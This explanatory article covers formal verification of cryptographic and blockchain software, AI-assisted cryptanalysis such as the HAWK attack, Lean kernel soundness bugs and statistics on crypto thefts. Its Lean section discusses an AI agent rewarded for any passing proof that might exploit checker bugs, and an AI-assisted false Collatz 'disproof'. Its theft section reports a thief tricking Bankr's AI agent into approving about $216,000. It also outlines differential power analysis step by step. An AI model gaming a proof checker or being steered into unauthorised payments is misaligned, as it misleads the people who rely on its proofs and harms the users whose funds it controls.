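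Symbolic Software concluded that incorrect code would pass proofs built on this file. That may be too strong, because Symbolic Software also reported that the developers had hidden the definition from the part of F* that searches for proofs. A search that uses only the axioms works as if the function multiplied correctly. The file was still unsafe to build on, since a later proof could have used the hidden definition.

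None of these four errors made the running program give a wrong answer. In the first three cases, the check that should have exposed the error was turned off. The errors are weak evidence against proofs that a computer has checked, and stronger evidence that users can't rely on the word "verified" in a project's documentation.

### Cryspen's reply and what followed

Cryspen's main reply came a week after Symbolic Software's first report. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Cryspen's chief research scientist, Bhargavan (2026), agreed with part of the criticism. Bhargavan wrote that verified libraries still have bugs and need manual review and testing as much as any other library. Cryspen had also started to rewrite its documentation to state more precisely what it had proved.

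Bhargavan's best evidence was HACL*, which Firefox and Linux have used for years. Its verified code compiles to 135,000 lines of C and assembly, and it also includes 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years, the developers twice found mistakes in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the unverified C, for example on types of computer that the team hadn't tested. A little over 1% of the code therefore seems to have caused most of the problems. This is a developer's summary rather than a full count, but it is what one would expect if the proofs worked and the weak point was the boundary between verified and unverified code.

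Bhargavan also stressed that libcrux was a young, pre-release library, and that Cryspen asked people to get in touch before relying on it. According to the libcrux documentation, most of the code is formally verified and each component lists its own status. Bhargavan added, "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code."

Symbolic Software answered within days with the first three errors described above, and found the wrong multiplication soon afterwards. Judging by these findings, Bhargavan's sentence still seems true of the program, but it is false if "verified code" includes the specifications and proofs, which users also need to be right. Bhargavan had also written that every change to the code must pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it, which is hard to reconcile with slow proofs that no script ever ran. The reply didn't mention hpke-rs or its repeated nonces.

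The two companies also disagree about how Cryspen handled the reports. Symbolic Software's *CE Labs' Approach to TLS* (2026) alleges that Cryspen closed four proposed fixes, blocked the company's account, called its disclosures irresponsible and then used the fixes without credit. In the reply, Bhargavan asked reviewers to work constructively and to be patient while Cryspen investigated. Cryspen later gave credit. Its two ML-DSA fixes of 4 March name the person who found the bugs, and an hpke-rs advisory in the GCVE database credits Kobeissi with first reporting the counter and the missing check.

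Kobeissi isn't neutral. Symbolic Software audits cryptographic software and released a competitor to hpke-rs in May. Kobeissi also gave Buterin feedback on his essay. But anyone can check most of the findings in the public code, and Cryspen's fixes confirm several of them.

Independent evidence also supports libcrux. The developer bshastry ran several implementations of ML-KEM on the same inputs and compared the results. In about 10 million runs that included libcrux, the results always matched.

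In April, Kobeissi turned to the hax tool in *Verification Facade* (2026), writing five small programs to show how the tool's translation can mislead. One program was meant to set one binary digit of a secret key to 0 but set it to 1. The next line told F* to assume that the digit was 0. This contradicted the code, and because anything can be proved from a contradiction, F* approved everything that followed.

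Another program contained a loop. To prove that a loop ends, F* needs a number that gets smaller on each pass. If the programmer didn't supply one, hax used 0 every time, so F* couldn't prove anything about what the loop did. ML-DSA depends on such a loop to discard candidate signatures that would leak the secret key.

Three of the five programs passed F*'s full check. The programs were demonstrations, not bugs in libcrux, and only a careless or dishonest programmer would write the false assumption. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* also acknowledges that hax does what it claims for simpler code with precise specifications, and that the loop problem had a one-line fix. Fixing some of the deeper gaps would require translating Rust at a later stage of compilation, as the tool Aeneas does.

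Cryspen began merging Aeneas into hax that same month, though not necessarily because of the paper. Cryspen's *hax 0.4* (2026) announced the result, a new route from Rust into Lean. The new version reports an error in some cases where hax used to drop a specification silently. It also puts a `sorry` wherever a proof still has to be written, so Lean can list the missing proofs.

### Moving the boundary outwards

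Buterin says some code in verified software was left unproved because proving it was too difficult, and AI is reducing that difficulty. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* describes a test in which AI wrote the internal specifications and proofs in 11.4 hours for about $467.

Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptography library as in libcrux. The two projects differed a lot in how well they documented the boundary between proved and unproved code, and in whether they ran their proofs automatically. Documenting the boundary and automating the proof runs take little work compared with writing the proofs.

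Help Net Security's *Apple makes its quantum-resistant encryption open source* (2026) reports that Apple verified its ML-DSA code and found that an early version lacked a step. The omission could have produced wrong output in rare cases, and ordinary testing would probably have missed it. Apple fixed the code before release. It still combines proofs with conventional testing because it considers the combination stronger than either alone.

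Proving more of a system also means writing more specifications. Chaudhuri and colleagues needed thousands of lines of them for Signal. As the unproved parts of a system shrink, mistakes in specifications will probably make up a larger share of its remaining bugs.

A specification can also omit something everyone would agree is essential. Bertie is an implementation of TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, and researchers have used it to study formal verification. Symbolic Software reports that Bertie's client never checked who had issued a website's certificate or whether the certificate was for the right website. An attacker could therefore have pretended to be any site, even though the connection was encrypted.

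### What a token contract has to guarantee

A complete list of requirements is hard to write even for a tiny program, such as the token transfer that turned 100 tokens into 140 when their owner sent 40 to themselves. Proving that the total supply stays constant and that only the owner can authorise a payment isn't enough, because a contract that does nothing also meets both requirements. The proof must also show that if Alice has enough tokens and authorises a payment of 40 to Bob, her balance falls by 40 and his rises by 40.

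| Faulty contract | Total supply stays constant | Only the owner can authorise payments | Authorised payments to other people arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads both balances before changing either | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Never checks who authorised a payment | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| Ignores every instruction | Holds | Holds | Fails |

A developer who proved any two of these properties could still release one of the three faulty contracts.

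All three properties can also hold during a theft. If a fake website tricks Alice into authorising a payment of 40 tokens to a thief, a correct contract will make the payment, because her authorisation passes the only test the contract can apply.

Buterin thinks no list of theorems can close this gap completely. He argues that people use "correct" to mean roughly that a program behaves as its users understand its developers to have intended, and "secure" to mean that it doesn't violate users' expectations or act against their interests. Both definitions compare a program with something in people's minds. An intention is in principle a mathematical object too, since brains follow physical laws, but it is far too complicated for anyone to write down, and people don't fully understand even their own intentions.

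MPost's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Multi‑Layered Intent Verification As Key To Strengthening Ethereum Security* (2026) reports that he had made a similar point about wallets in February. Even "send money to Bob" is ambiguous, because the wallet has to represent Bob with something like an address, which may be the wrong one. If the blockchain splits in two, people may also disagree about which version of the currency is real.

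Buterin proposes that users express what they want in several overlapping ways, and that the system act only when these agree. A wallet might show Alice a simulation of the payment, require a second key for large amounts and enforce a spending limit she set earlier. Any of these might have stopped the payment to the thief, which the contract's theorems could not prevent. Buterin would also use a language model to flag unusual payments, but never to make the decision alone.

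### When several descriptions agree

The same principle is behind Buterin's advice to programmers to combine types, tests and proofs. The third error in libcrux shows how this could work. ML-KEM converts polynomials into a special form in which it can multiply them faster, and must convert the product back before adding it to anything in the ordinary form. The Rust program did this, and a comment in the code described it correctly, but the F* specification left the conversion out. Cryspen's developers had described the same calculation three times, and one description differed from the other two. Comparing the program with the specification would have exposed the error, but the build system never compared them.

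Even when a computer compares the descriptions, it can't find a mistake that they all share. In Buterin's example, agents prove ten EVMs equivalent to the same readable version. That version is the only description of what an EVM should do, so the proofs won't reveal a mistake in it. Suppose instead that ten teams each read Ethereum's rules, write their own EVM, and try to prove all ten equivalent. If one team misread a rule, the proof will fail and somebody will investigate.

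Comparing descriptions catches mistakes much less reliably if the descriptions aren't independent. Suppose each description has a 50% chance of containing a certain mistake. If ten descriptions are independent, all of them will contain it about once in 1,000 cases. But suppose there is a 10% chance that something they have in common, such as an ambiguous sentence in the rules, causes the same mistake in all of them. Then the chance that nobody notices is at least 10%, and adding more descriptions won't reduce it.

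If one AI model writes the program, the tests, the readable version and the theorems, it may misunderstand the request in the same way each time. All four will then be consistent with each other, and the developer may become more confident in the program despite the error. Asking the model to play ten different friends will produce a longer list of properties, but not necessarily ten independent opinions.

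AI-written descriptions can still be useful when they can be compared with something outside the model, as was possible for the agents that exposed errors in the CLEVER benchmark.

A new cryptography library called Verified Garbage, which its makers call experimental, will test this on a larger scale. Verified Garbage (2026) announced on 28 November that language models had implemented the entire library. It covers every algorithm used by a popular Python package, for six types of processor. For each algorithm, Lean proofs show that the assembly code matches a specification and that its running time doesn't reveal secrets. If a specification misstates a standard, the code for all six processors will contain the same error, and every proof will still pass.

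In cryptography, other people can find such an error fairly easily. The standards are public, and many come with worked examples. Older libraries such as OpenSSL implement the same algorithms, so anyone can run the new code and an older library on the same input and compare the results. A new smart contract often has no published standard or earlier version to compare it with. Its developers would have to get independent descriptions another way, such as by asking future users and outside auditors to write down what the contract must never do before they see the code.

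## What a proof assumes: hard mathematics, hardware and the checker

A security theorem guarantees security only under certain assumptions. The theorem about Signal's key exchange limits an eavesdropper's advantage over guessing to at most the advantage that a related program has at solving the DDH problem. If no such program has an advantage above one in 2^100, neither does any eavesdropper. If somebody finds a fast way to solve DDH, the limit rises to 1 and the theorem no longer rules out any attack, though Lean would still accept the proof.

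The theorem also assumes that the computer doesn't leak the key while running the program, and anyone relying on the theorem assumes that Lean accepted the proof correctly. In 2026, AI undermined a mathematical assumption behind one signature scheme and helped people find several bugs in Lean.

### The attack on HAWK

Nobody has proved that DDH, or any other problem that public-key cryptography relies on, is hard. Cryptographers trust these problems because talented people have tried for years to solve them and failed. Their failure is weaker evidence if an AI system can make years' worth of attempts in a few days.

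HAWK was a quantum-resistant signature scheme. On 14 May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, the American standards institute NIST advanced it to the third round of a competition for new signature standards (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026). HAWK relied on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. To recover a HAWK key, an attacker has to find a hidden transformation between two lattices.

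Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already shown that an extra symmetry in HAWK's lattice would let an attacker work in about half as many dimensions. They said this didn't affect HAWK, because nobody knew of such a symmetry. Claude Mythos Preview then found one. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher in charge wasn't an expert on lattices and mostly gave advice on managing the project. One of the model's agents had dismissed the key idea as infeasible before another made it work.

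The Hacker News (2026) gives the old and new estimates of the work needed to recover a key. The first row uses a different measure of work than the other two rows.

| Version | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a practice target for researchers | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 |

Anthropic's code should recover a HAWK-256 key in under four hours on a 96-core server. The versions meant for real use remain impractical to break, since 2^108 operations would take about ten million years at a billion billion operations a second. HAWK's designers still withdrew it on 29 July, a day after Anthropic published the attack. They confirmed that the attack roughly halves the size of the hardest step, and that doubling HAWK's parameters to compensate would make it uncompetitive.

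Formal verification couldn't have prevented this. Even if a team had proved HAWK's code correct down to the last machine instruction, and proved that forging a signature was as hard as the lattice problem, those theorems would still be true after the attack.

The competition also worked as it should, since HAWK was withdrawn before anyone had deployed it. Other candidates had failed at a late stage before AI was involved. One was SIKE, which researchers broke in about an hour on a laptop.

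### Why some cryptography is more exposed

The HAWK attack used no fundamentally new mathematics. In Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green finds this the most concerning part, because AI is good at applying known tools more thoroughly than anyone has before.

Green expects public-key cryptography to suffer more from this than symmetric ciphers, in which both sides share one key. A public-key system needs a calculation that is easy in one direction and hard in the other, plus a secret that makes the hard direction easy for its owner. People have found only a handful of suitable mathematical problems, all highly structured, and too few researchers have studied them to be certain that no good attacks remain. Symmetric ciphers don't need such a secret, so their designers can make the calculation as messy as they like.

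Anthropic's other main result fits this view. Mythos Preview made an attack on AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, 200 to 800 times faster. But the attack works only on a weakened version with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten, and the attacker would first have to get about 2^105 chosen messages encrypted under the same key.

The HAWK result was easier to check than the AES one, because anyone can run the attack on the practice version and see whether it recovers the key. Two researchers spent nearly a month convincing themselves that the model's reasoning about AES was right, because nobody can run that attack. Green suggests Lean proofs for results of this kind, though experts would still have to check the theorem statements.

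CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks released eight days before the attack on HAWK, provides some evidence that the attack wasn't a fluke. Each of the five models tested broke between 65% and 86% of the easier schemes and between six and 12 full-strength ones.

### The October warnings

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model. Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, responded by calling on the crypto industry to plan for "bunker mode". The Block reports that he thought ECDSA, the elliptic-curve signature scheme that protects most crypto wallets, might be broken before quantum computers can do it. He said this could happen within months in the worst case.

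Buterin extended the warning to lattices. Most plans for quantum computers assumed that elliptic curves would break while hashes and lattices stayed safe. He saw a good chance that the practical security of lattices would "take serious hits" from two years of AI mathematics. That would affect ML-DSA, the signature standard that libcrux implements, and fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it.

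In CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Warns AI Could Weaken Crypto Security in 2 Years*, Buterin's precedent is RSA, an older system that depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. A simple method finds a prime factor p in roughly √p steps. It would need about 2^128 steps to factor a 64-byte number made from two 32-byte primes, so a number of that size would be quite safe. But mathematicians later developed a much better method, the number field sieve, and used it to factor a number of that size in 1999. RSA keys now need nearly 400 bytes. Buterin asks whether elliptic curves and lattices have similar weaknesses that people haven't been clever enough to find. He considers an improvement of that size against lattices very plausible if AI produces 50 years of mathematics in two.

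Both warnings are forecasts, and the HAWK attack supports them only indirectly. Anthropic says the attack doesn't affect NIST's other candidates or lattice cryptography in general. RSA's history is also somewhat reassuring, because people kept using it with keys about six times as long. Buterin likewise recommends larger parameters wherever people have to use lattices. Larger parameters help if people choose them before a better attack arrives, but they can't protect messages that somebody has already recorded.

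Drake also recommended that people who hold crypto move their funds to fresh addresses in a controlled way. An Ethereum address is a hash of the owner's public key, and the key stays hidden until the owner first signs a transaction. Until then, a thief who can break elliptic curves has no key to attack. Buterin agreed that moving is a good precaution if it is easy, but warned against rushing, since he has lost more to botched migrations than to hacks.

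He suggested collecting signatures privately for wallets that need several people to sign, to shorten the time between revealing a key and retiring it. He also urged developers of privacy protocols not to put encrypted notes on a blockchain. The record is permanent, so anyone who breaks the encryption years later could read all the notes.

### Why Ethereum prefers hashes

Ethereum's long-term plan favours signatures that rely only on hash functions, such as the ladders in Buterin's SPHINCS example. A hash function needs no secret shortcut, so its designers can aim to make it as messy as a symmetric cipher. Most other signature schemes hash the message before signing it, so they depend on a hash function as well as a second assumption that could fail. Hash-based signatures avoid that second assumption, and so do STARKs.

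According to Ethereum's roadmap, validators will replace their current signatures, called BLS, with a hash-based scheme called leanXMSS. The disadvantage is that leanXMSS signatures are larger and, unlike BLS signatures, can't be merged directly, so Ethereum needs leanVM to combine them. The change reduces the mathematical risk but adds a lot of complicated software. That is probably a good trade for Ethereum, because formal verification can find mistakes in software but can't make a mathematical problem hard to solve.

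Hash functions also differ in how much mathematical structure they have. Poseidon is popular in zero-knowledge systems because it uses simple arithmetic that takes little computation to prove, but this gives it more structure than older designs. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview has improved attacks on Poseidon by less than a factor of ten. That removes at most about 3.3 bits of security, which isn't dangerous by itself.

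Hashes can't replace everything. Buterin noted that public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate privately without first sharing a secret, can't be built from hashes alone. A scheme that Ralph Merkle devised in the 1970s shows how close one can get:

1. Alice picks a million random numbers between one and a trillion, and publishes their hashes.
2. Bob hashes random numbers from the same range until he gets a hash on Alice's list. Each try has a one-in-a-million chance, so this takes about a million tries.
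3. Bob tells Alice which hash matched. Both now know the number behind it, which becomes their shared secret.

An eavesdropper sees only the hash and has to search the whole range, which takes half a trillion tries on average. This gives Alice and Bob an advantage, but it is too small. To force the eavesdropper to do about 2^128 work, they would each have to compute around 2^64 hashes, which would take nearly 600 years at a billion hashes a second.

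In 1989 Russell Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich proved that every scheme that uses the hash function only as a black box has a limit of this kind. Later work showed that Merkle's scheme is roughly the best possible, because an eavesdropper needs at most about the square of the number of hashes Alice and Bob compute. A secure scheme needs a function with structure that Alice and Bob can use, and an attacker may be able to use it too.

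Messaging apps, secure websites and private payments therefore can't rely on hashes alone, as Ethereum's signatures can. They can combine two unrelated mathematical problems, as Signal does with Diffie–Hellman and a lattice-based method, so that an eavesdropper has to break both. AI attacks could be useful for testing anything still in development. Green points out that the world is already replacing its old public-key algorithms, which makes this the best possible time to discover that a replacement is weak.

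### How a chip leaks a key

Most theorems about programs treat the computer as a machine that reveals nothing except its outputs. But the amount of power a real chip uses depends slightly on the data it is handling. Buterin describes an attacker a few metres away who picks up these fluctuations over hundreds of thousands of encryptions and works out the key. The technique, called differential power analysis, goes roughly like this:

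1. The attacker records the chip's power use while it encrypts many known messages.
2. They guess one byte of the key, which has 256 possible values.
3. Using that guess, they calculate one binary digit that the chip would have handled partway through each encryption, and sort the recordings into two groups by whether the digit is 0 or 1.
4. They average each group. If the guess is right, the two averages differ slightly at the moment the chip handled that digit. If it is wrong, the sorting is close to random and the difference mostly disappears.

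The attacker can test each byte separately, so a 16-byte key takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses instead of 2^128. Averaging can reveal tiny signals. If the noise in one recording is 50 times as large as the signal, averaging 100,000 recordings reduces the noise to about a sixth of the signal.

A common defence is to split every secret digit into random shares. With two shares, the chip represents a secret 0 as either (0, 0) or (1, 1), and a secret 1 as either (0, 1) or (1, 0), choosing at random each time. Each share is 0 half the time whatever the secret is, so seeing only one share reveals nothing about the secret.

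Proving that this works for a whole circuit requires a mathematical description of what the attacker can see. In the d-probing model, the attacker can read the exact values at any d points in the circuit and nothing else. The theorem is that those d values have the same probabilities whatever the secret is. This takes at least d + 1 shares, and most of the effort goes into showing that the circuit never combines too many of them.

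The model leaves out what happens when one value replaces another. Suppose the chip stores the first of two shares in a register and then overwrites it with the second. The power this takes depends on whether the stored digit changes:

| Secret | Possible shares | Does the stored digit change? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) or (1, 1) | Never |
| 1 | (0, 1) or (1, 0) | Always |

The attacker learns the secret by watching a single point, even though the theorem correctly shows that reading one value at one point is harmless. The signal depends on both the old value and the new one, so one probe has the effect of two.

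Designers can clear the register between the two shares, or they can assume that every observed point reveals two values and use 2d + 1 shares to withstand d observations. Either way, they have to know which values overwrite each other, and a proof about machine instructions may not show this. The RISC-V specification describes what each instruction does but leaves the circuit design to chip makers, and the circuits can hold temporary values that no program can see.

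These attacks threaten only devices that hold secrets. A hardware wallet holds a key, and a thief may have the wallet for weeks. An EVM processes public transactions and has no key to leak. Proofs about running time, like those in Verified Garbage, don't cover power use.

AI seems likely to change less here than in mathematics. It could take over the long, repetitive proofs about shares and also help attackers interpret their recordings. But somebody still has to measure a particular chip to find out what it leaks. Buterin hopes that hardware will become one of the secure cores, at least for computations that don't need top performance.

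### Bugs in Lean's kernel

Lean stores a proof as one large expression. The kernel uses a fixed set of logical rules to work out what that expression proves, then checks that this is the theorem the author claimed. A mistake in how the kernel applies the rules could let somebody prove a contradiction and, from that, any statement.

For many years people found very few such mistakes, but several became known in the summer of 2026. Patrick Hulin found one with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release notes of 22 July (2026). That bug didn't affect people who checked proofs with comparator, which runs the kernel separately from the author's code.

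On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof", containing no `sorry`, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and tripling odd ones and adding 1. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour. De Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026) explains that the kernel builds a helper definition when it processes certain data types. Some parameters disappeared from that definition, so the kernel never checked them. Lean's notes on the fix warn that somebody could exploit the bug even against comparator.

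The Lean 4.33.0 release notes of 10 August list twelve changes to the kernel, five of which fix definite soundness bugs. Two of the five, including the Collatz bug, could let an invalid proof pass comparator unless the user also ran a different kernel.

Flaws outside the kernel can also cause trouble. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean's blue check marks beside a nonsensical proof. The company had found the flaw, in a function for cutting up text, while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Flaws like this are a good reason to reject proofs that rely on the results of compiled code, as Ye and colleagues did in their benchmark.

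A kernel bug helps a thief only if somebody has used it to "prove" that unsafe code is safe. An honest developer is unlikely to do that by accident, since triggering the Collatz bug required sending a malformed definition straight to the kernel. The danger is greater when users accept code and proofs from strangers, or when an AI agent is rewarded for any proof that passes. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) wrote in December that he had not yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

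### Checking one kernel against another

The main protection is to run the same proof through kernels written by different people. Lean FRO lists its own kernel, written in C++, along with nanoda, in Rust, and lean4lean, in Lean. If they disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* adds that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another.

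The Collatz file is a reason not to rely on this too heavily. It also passed a week-old copy of nanoda, which checked the parameters that the official kernel missed but had an unrelated bug. The file was built so that the old nanoda would accept the expression that the official kernel never checked. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the model had seen the public report of nanoda's bug. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its developer had carried over that part of the design. So users need up-to-date versions, and kernels that share a design add less protection than the same number of independent ones.

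Breitner reports that 36 checkers are now in a public comparison called the Lean Kernel Arena. Its test files record past mistakes. Lean's *Test "nat-rec-rules"*, for example, defines the whole numbers with a faulty calculation rule. Arithmetic on particular numbers is still correct because the checker has a built-in shortcut for it, but reasoning about an unspecified number uses the faulty rule. The shortcut and the rule give different answers, which leads to a contradiction. The checker Nanoda accepted the file until its developer fixed the problem.

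A better remedy is to verify the checker. In July Breitner began with a version of nanoda that justified each step in set theory as it ran, but this was too slow. He later created con-leche, which comes with a proof that it can never accept a false theorem, assuming that set theory is consistent. This rules out mistakes in Lean's underlying logic as well as programming errors. Users still have to trust the compiler that turns con-leche into a program and the computer it runs on.

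### Seventeen million lines

Con-leche was soon put to an extreme test. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Claude. The hypothesis is about where a certain function equals zero, which affects how prime numbers are spread out. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, more than twice as long as DeepMind's proof about Signal, and no person could read it all.

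By the next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) had certified the result. Dozens of people had compiled the code and got the same exported proof, a file of inert data that can't interfere with the programs that check it. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem exactly matched the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

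Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded the individual checks. Lean's kernel accepted all 175,187 files of the proof. Nanoda accepted the exported version in 28 minutes, and con-leche did so in just over three. Lean4lean reached its step limit on five files and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, returned no verdict, the safe response, because they didn't support one of the proof's data types. A newer version of con-leche could handle that type.

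The statement was much easier to check than Signal's thousands of lines of specifications. It takes two lines in Mathlib, and experts had carefully reviewed those lines and the definitions behind them.

Buterin wants each user's computer to check a proof before running the code. Con-leche needed about 50 gigabytes of memory for the Riemann proof, which is more than most laptops have. A proof about a wallet or a token contract should be far smaller.

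## Which software to verify, and how much crypto theft that would prevent

A phone or laptop runs far more software than anyone plans to verify. Buterin predicts that software will split into a secure core, which controls whatever matters most, and insecure edges, which run in sandboxes with only the permissions they need. The core still protects the user when an edge fails, but the user can lose everything if the core itself fails. He therefore wants developers to use AI's extra capacity to make the core safer instead of adding features, and to keep it small or even shrink it.

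He names four candidates for secure cores:

- the kernel of an operating system, or at least part of it;
- Ethereum;
- hardware, at least for undemanding computations;
- systems for connected devices, such as locks and cameras that use the internet.

The kernel is an obvious choice for verification because it enforces the sandboxes, and it depends on the hardware. Connected devices also make sense because their owners seldom update them and a failure can do physical harm.

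Confinement limits damage by reducing what a thief can steal by taking over any one part of a program. In a wallet, for example, one part might display prices, another prepare payments, and a small core hold the key and sign. The price display has to contact a server but never needs the key, so a thief who takes it over can show false prices but can't sign anything. A thief who takes over the part that prepares payments can ask the core to send all the money away. If the core refuses to send more than $200 a day without a second confirmation, a user with $10,000 loses $200 on the first day and has time to notice.

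The weak point is the second confirmation. The user decides by looking at a screen, and a malicious interface can show Bob's name above a thief's address. A payment screen that doesn't mislead users is hard to specify. It has to show the right address and amount, in text large enough to read, with no other window covering it. It also can't use a name or picture that people would mistake for somebody else's, which depends on what people notice. Every new feature adds requirements, until reading the specification is as much work as reading the code.

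One partial remedy is to move a small piece of the interface into the core. Many hardware wallets have their own screen, and the requirement that it show exactly the address and amount the device will sign is short enough to specify.

### Small cores or whole programs?

Buterin's call in September 2026 to verify whole programs is mostly compatible with a plan that leaves code outside the core unverified, depending on what counts as one program. If two pieces of code share memory, a bug in either can corrupt the other, so both belong to the core and need verification, whatever their developers call them. If a verified sandbox separates them, developers can safely leave the less important piece unverified.

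But Buterin's ambitions did grow, and according to CoinGape, he now wants to "push the open source, secure and verifiable paradigm up and down the full stack". His list in May already included the operating system and hardware, so the main change is at the edges of the stack.

In October, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced a project that suggests how developers could verify some of the edges too. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* explains that Claude turned existing fuzz tests into specifications, then proved that 239 entry points to the libraries can't crash under stated conditions. The proof assistant Rocq checked the results. One of the bugs Claude found, in an image decoder, would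 be unlikely to show up in ordinary fuzzing because it appears only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory.

"It doesn't crash" is an easy specification to write because it doesn't depend on what the library is for, so the same sentence works for an image decoder and a text parser. It is also weak, because a wallet's interface could satisfy it and still show the wrong address. The proofs so far cover only programs that do one thing at a time, in a simplified model of Linux.

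### How thieves take crypto

Bugs in smart contracts cause most crypto thefts but a minority of the losses. TRM Labs' *TRM's New Crypto Crime Report Shows Illicit Flows Hit a Record* counts $2.87 billion stolen in nearly 150 hacks in 2025. TRM attributes $2.2 billion of this to attacks on infrastructure, such as keys and wallets, according to TodayOnChain. For 2026, CryptoPotato's *Crypto Hacks Drain $1.1B in First Half of 2026* reports figures from the security firm Blockaid, and iProUP's *El mercado cripto sufrió más de 100 ataques en 3 meses* reports figures from the security firm Hacken. CryptoPotato's *Crypto Lost $3.63B to Exploits Since 2025* reports a count over a longer period by the market data company CoinGecko.

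| Count | Total lost | Keys, infrastructure or suppliers | Contract bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM Labs, 2025 | $2.87 billion | 76% | At most 24% |
| Blockaid, first half of 2026 | $1.1 billion | 72% | At most 28% |
| Hacken, third quarter of 2026 | $1.18 billion | 77% | 19% |
| CoinGecko, January 2025 to July 2026 | $3.63 billion | About 50% | 15% |

The firms define their categories differently, and the "at most" figures are what remains after subtracting thefts attributed to infrastructure or keys. A few huge thefts also dominate the totals. The theft from the exchange Bybit made up $1.46 billion of TRM's figure for 2025. Without it, infrastructure attacks would have accounted for $0.74 billion and everything else for $0.67 billion.

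Quarterly trends are even less reliable. MEXC News' *Crypto Hack Losses Drop 37% in Q3 2025 as Code Exploits Fall* cites figures from the security firm CertiK showing that losses from code bugs fell from $272 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $78 million in the third, and suggests that efforts to harden code may be paying off. But the second-quarter total included a theft from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, that exploited a faulty overflow check. CoinGeek's *Digital asset hack losses fall, but attack frequency stays high* puts that theft at a reported $260 million, so it probably explains most of the drop.

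Contract bugs account for a much larger share of incidents than of dollars lost. TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* classifies 125 of 207 hacks in the first half of 2026 as contract exploits. Hacken counted 71 contract exploits among 107 hacks in the third quarter, when the median loss was only $670,000.

Dividing thefts into five causes helps in assessing Buterin's argument. None of the counts cited here uses exactly these categories, so the amounts come from different firms and periods and shouldn't be added together.

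| Cause | Examples of losses | Would a correct proof have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Contract bugs | $546 million, January 2025 to July 2026 (CoinGecko) | Usually, if the theorem covered the property that failed |
| Stolen or misused keys | About $790 million, first half of 2026 (Blockaid) | No, though a proved limit could have reduced the loss |
| Compromised interfaces | $1.46 billion from Bybit (TRM Labs) | No, if the proof covered only the contract |
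| Price manipulation | Losses at Bitget, Binance and Hyperliquid (CoinGecko) | Only if developers had specified a rule against it |
| Deception | $410 million from phishing in part of 2025 (CertiK) | No |

Deception is the largest category if it includes ordinary scams. TRM estimates that people sent about $35 billion to fraud schemes in 2025, 12 times as much as hackers stole. Thieves can also deceive software. In May 2026, a thief tricked an AI agent run by the company Bankr into approving a transaction worth about $216,000.

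Price manipulation is a borderline case. Suppose a lending contract accepts a rarely traded token as collateral and lends up to 70% of its market value. A thief owns a million tokens worth $1 each, spends $500,000 buying more to push the price to $10, borrows $7 million and never repays it. The contract has followed its rules, and it is still true that every loan was backed by enough collateral at the current market price. Developers could instead require that the price the contract uses never rises by more than 5% an hour, and prove that the code enforces this, but they would have to think of the attack first.

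### Software flaws outside contracts

The contract category is too narrow a measure of what verification could prevent, because thieves also exploit bugs in other software. The three largest such thefts in Hacken's third-quarter count cost $822 million:

- Bitget, an exchange, lost $387 million through a flaw in another company's security product.
- Liquid Network, a blockchain linked to Bitcoin, lost $320 million when a flaw let someone create about 4,000 unbacked tokens and exchange them for real bitcoin.
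- Users of Coldcard, a hardware wallet, lost $115 million because firmware from 2021 generated seeds, the random numbers behind their keys, that thieves could reconstruct.

The Liquid theft is a good candidate for prevention by proof because the property to prove, "every token has a bitcoin behind it", is short and precise. Coldcard is a harder case. A proof could show that the firmware puts every random digit from the chip into the seed, but not that the chip's digits are random. Coldcard's later firmware makes users add their own randomness to each new seed. Coldcard is also the kind of simple device that could serve as a secure core, so its failure is a reason not to assume that simple hardware is safe before anyone has verified it.

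If proofs had stopped the Liquid and Coldcard thefts and every contract exploit, they would have prevented 56% of the quarter's gross losses. That is an upper limit for those categories. The share would have been much lower in 2025, when the Bybit theft alone made up half the total.

The net benefit would be smaller because victims recover more money after bugs than after key thefts. People who called themselves ethical hackers returned $272 million to Liquid. After a thief took $120 million from Tectonic, a lending service, the operators of the Cronos blockchain reversed 114 minutes of its history, undoing about $111 million in transactions. These two cases account for almost all of the $387 million that Hacken counts as returned or reversed that quarter. Blockaid finds that money taken with stolen keys usually disappears through services that hide its origin.

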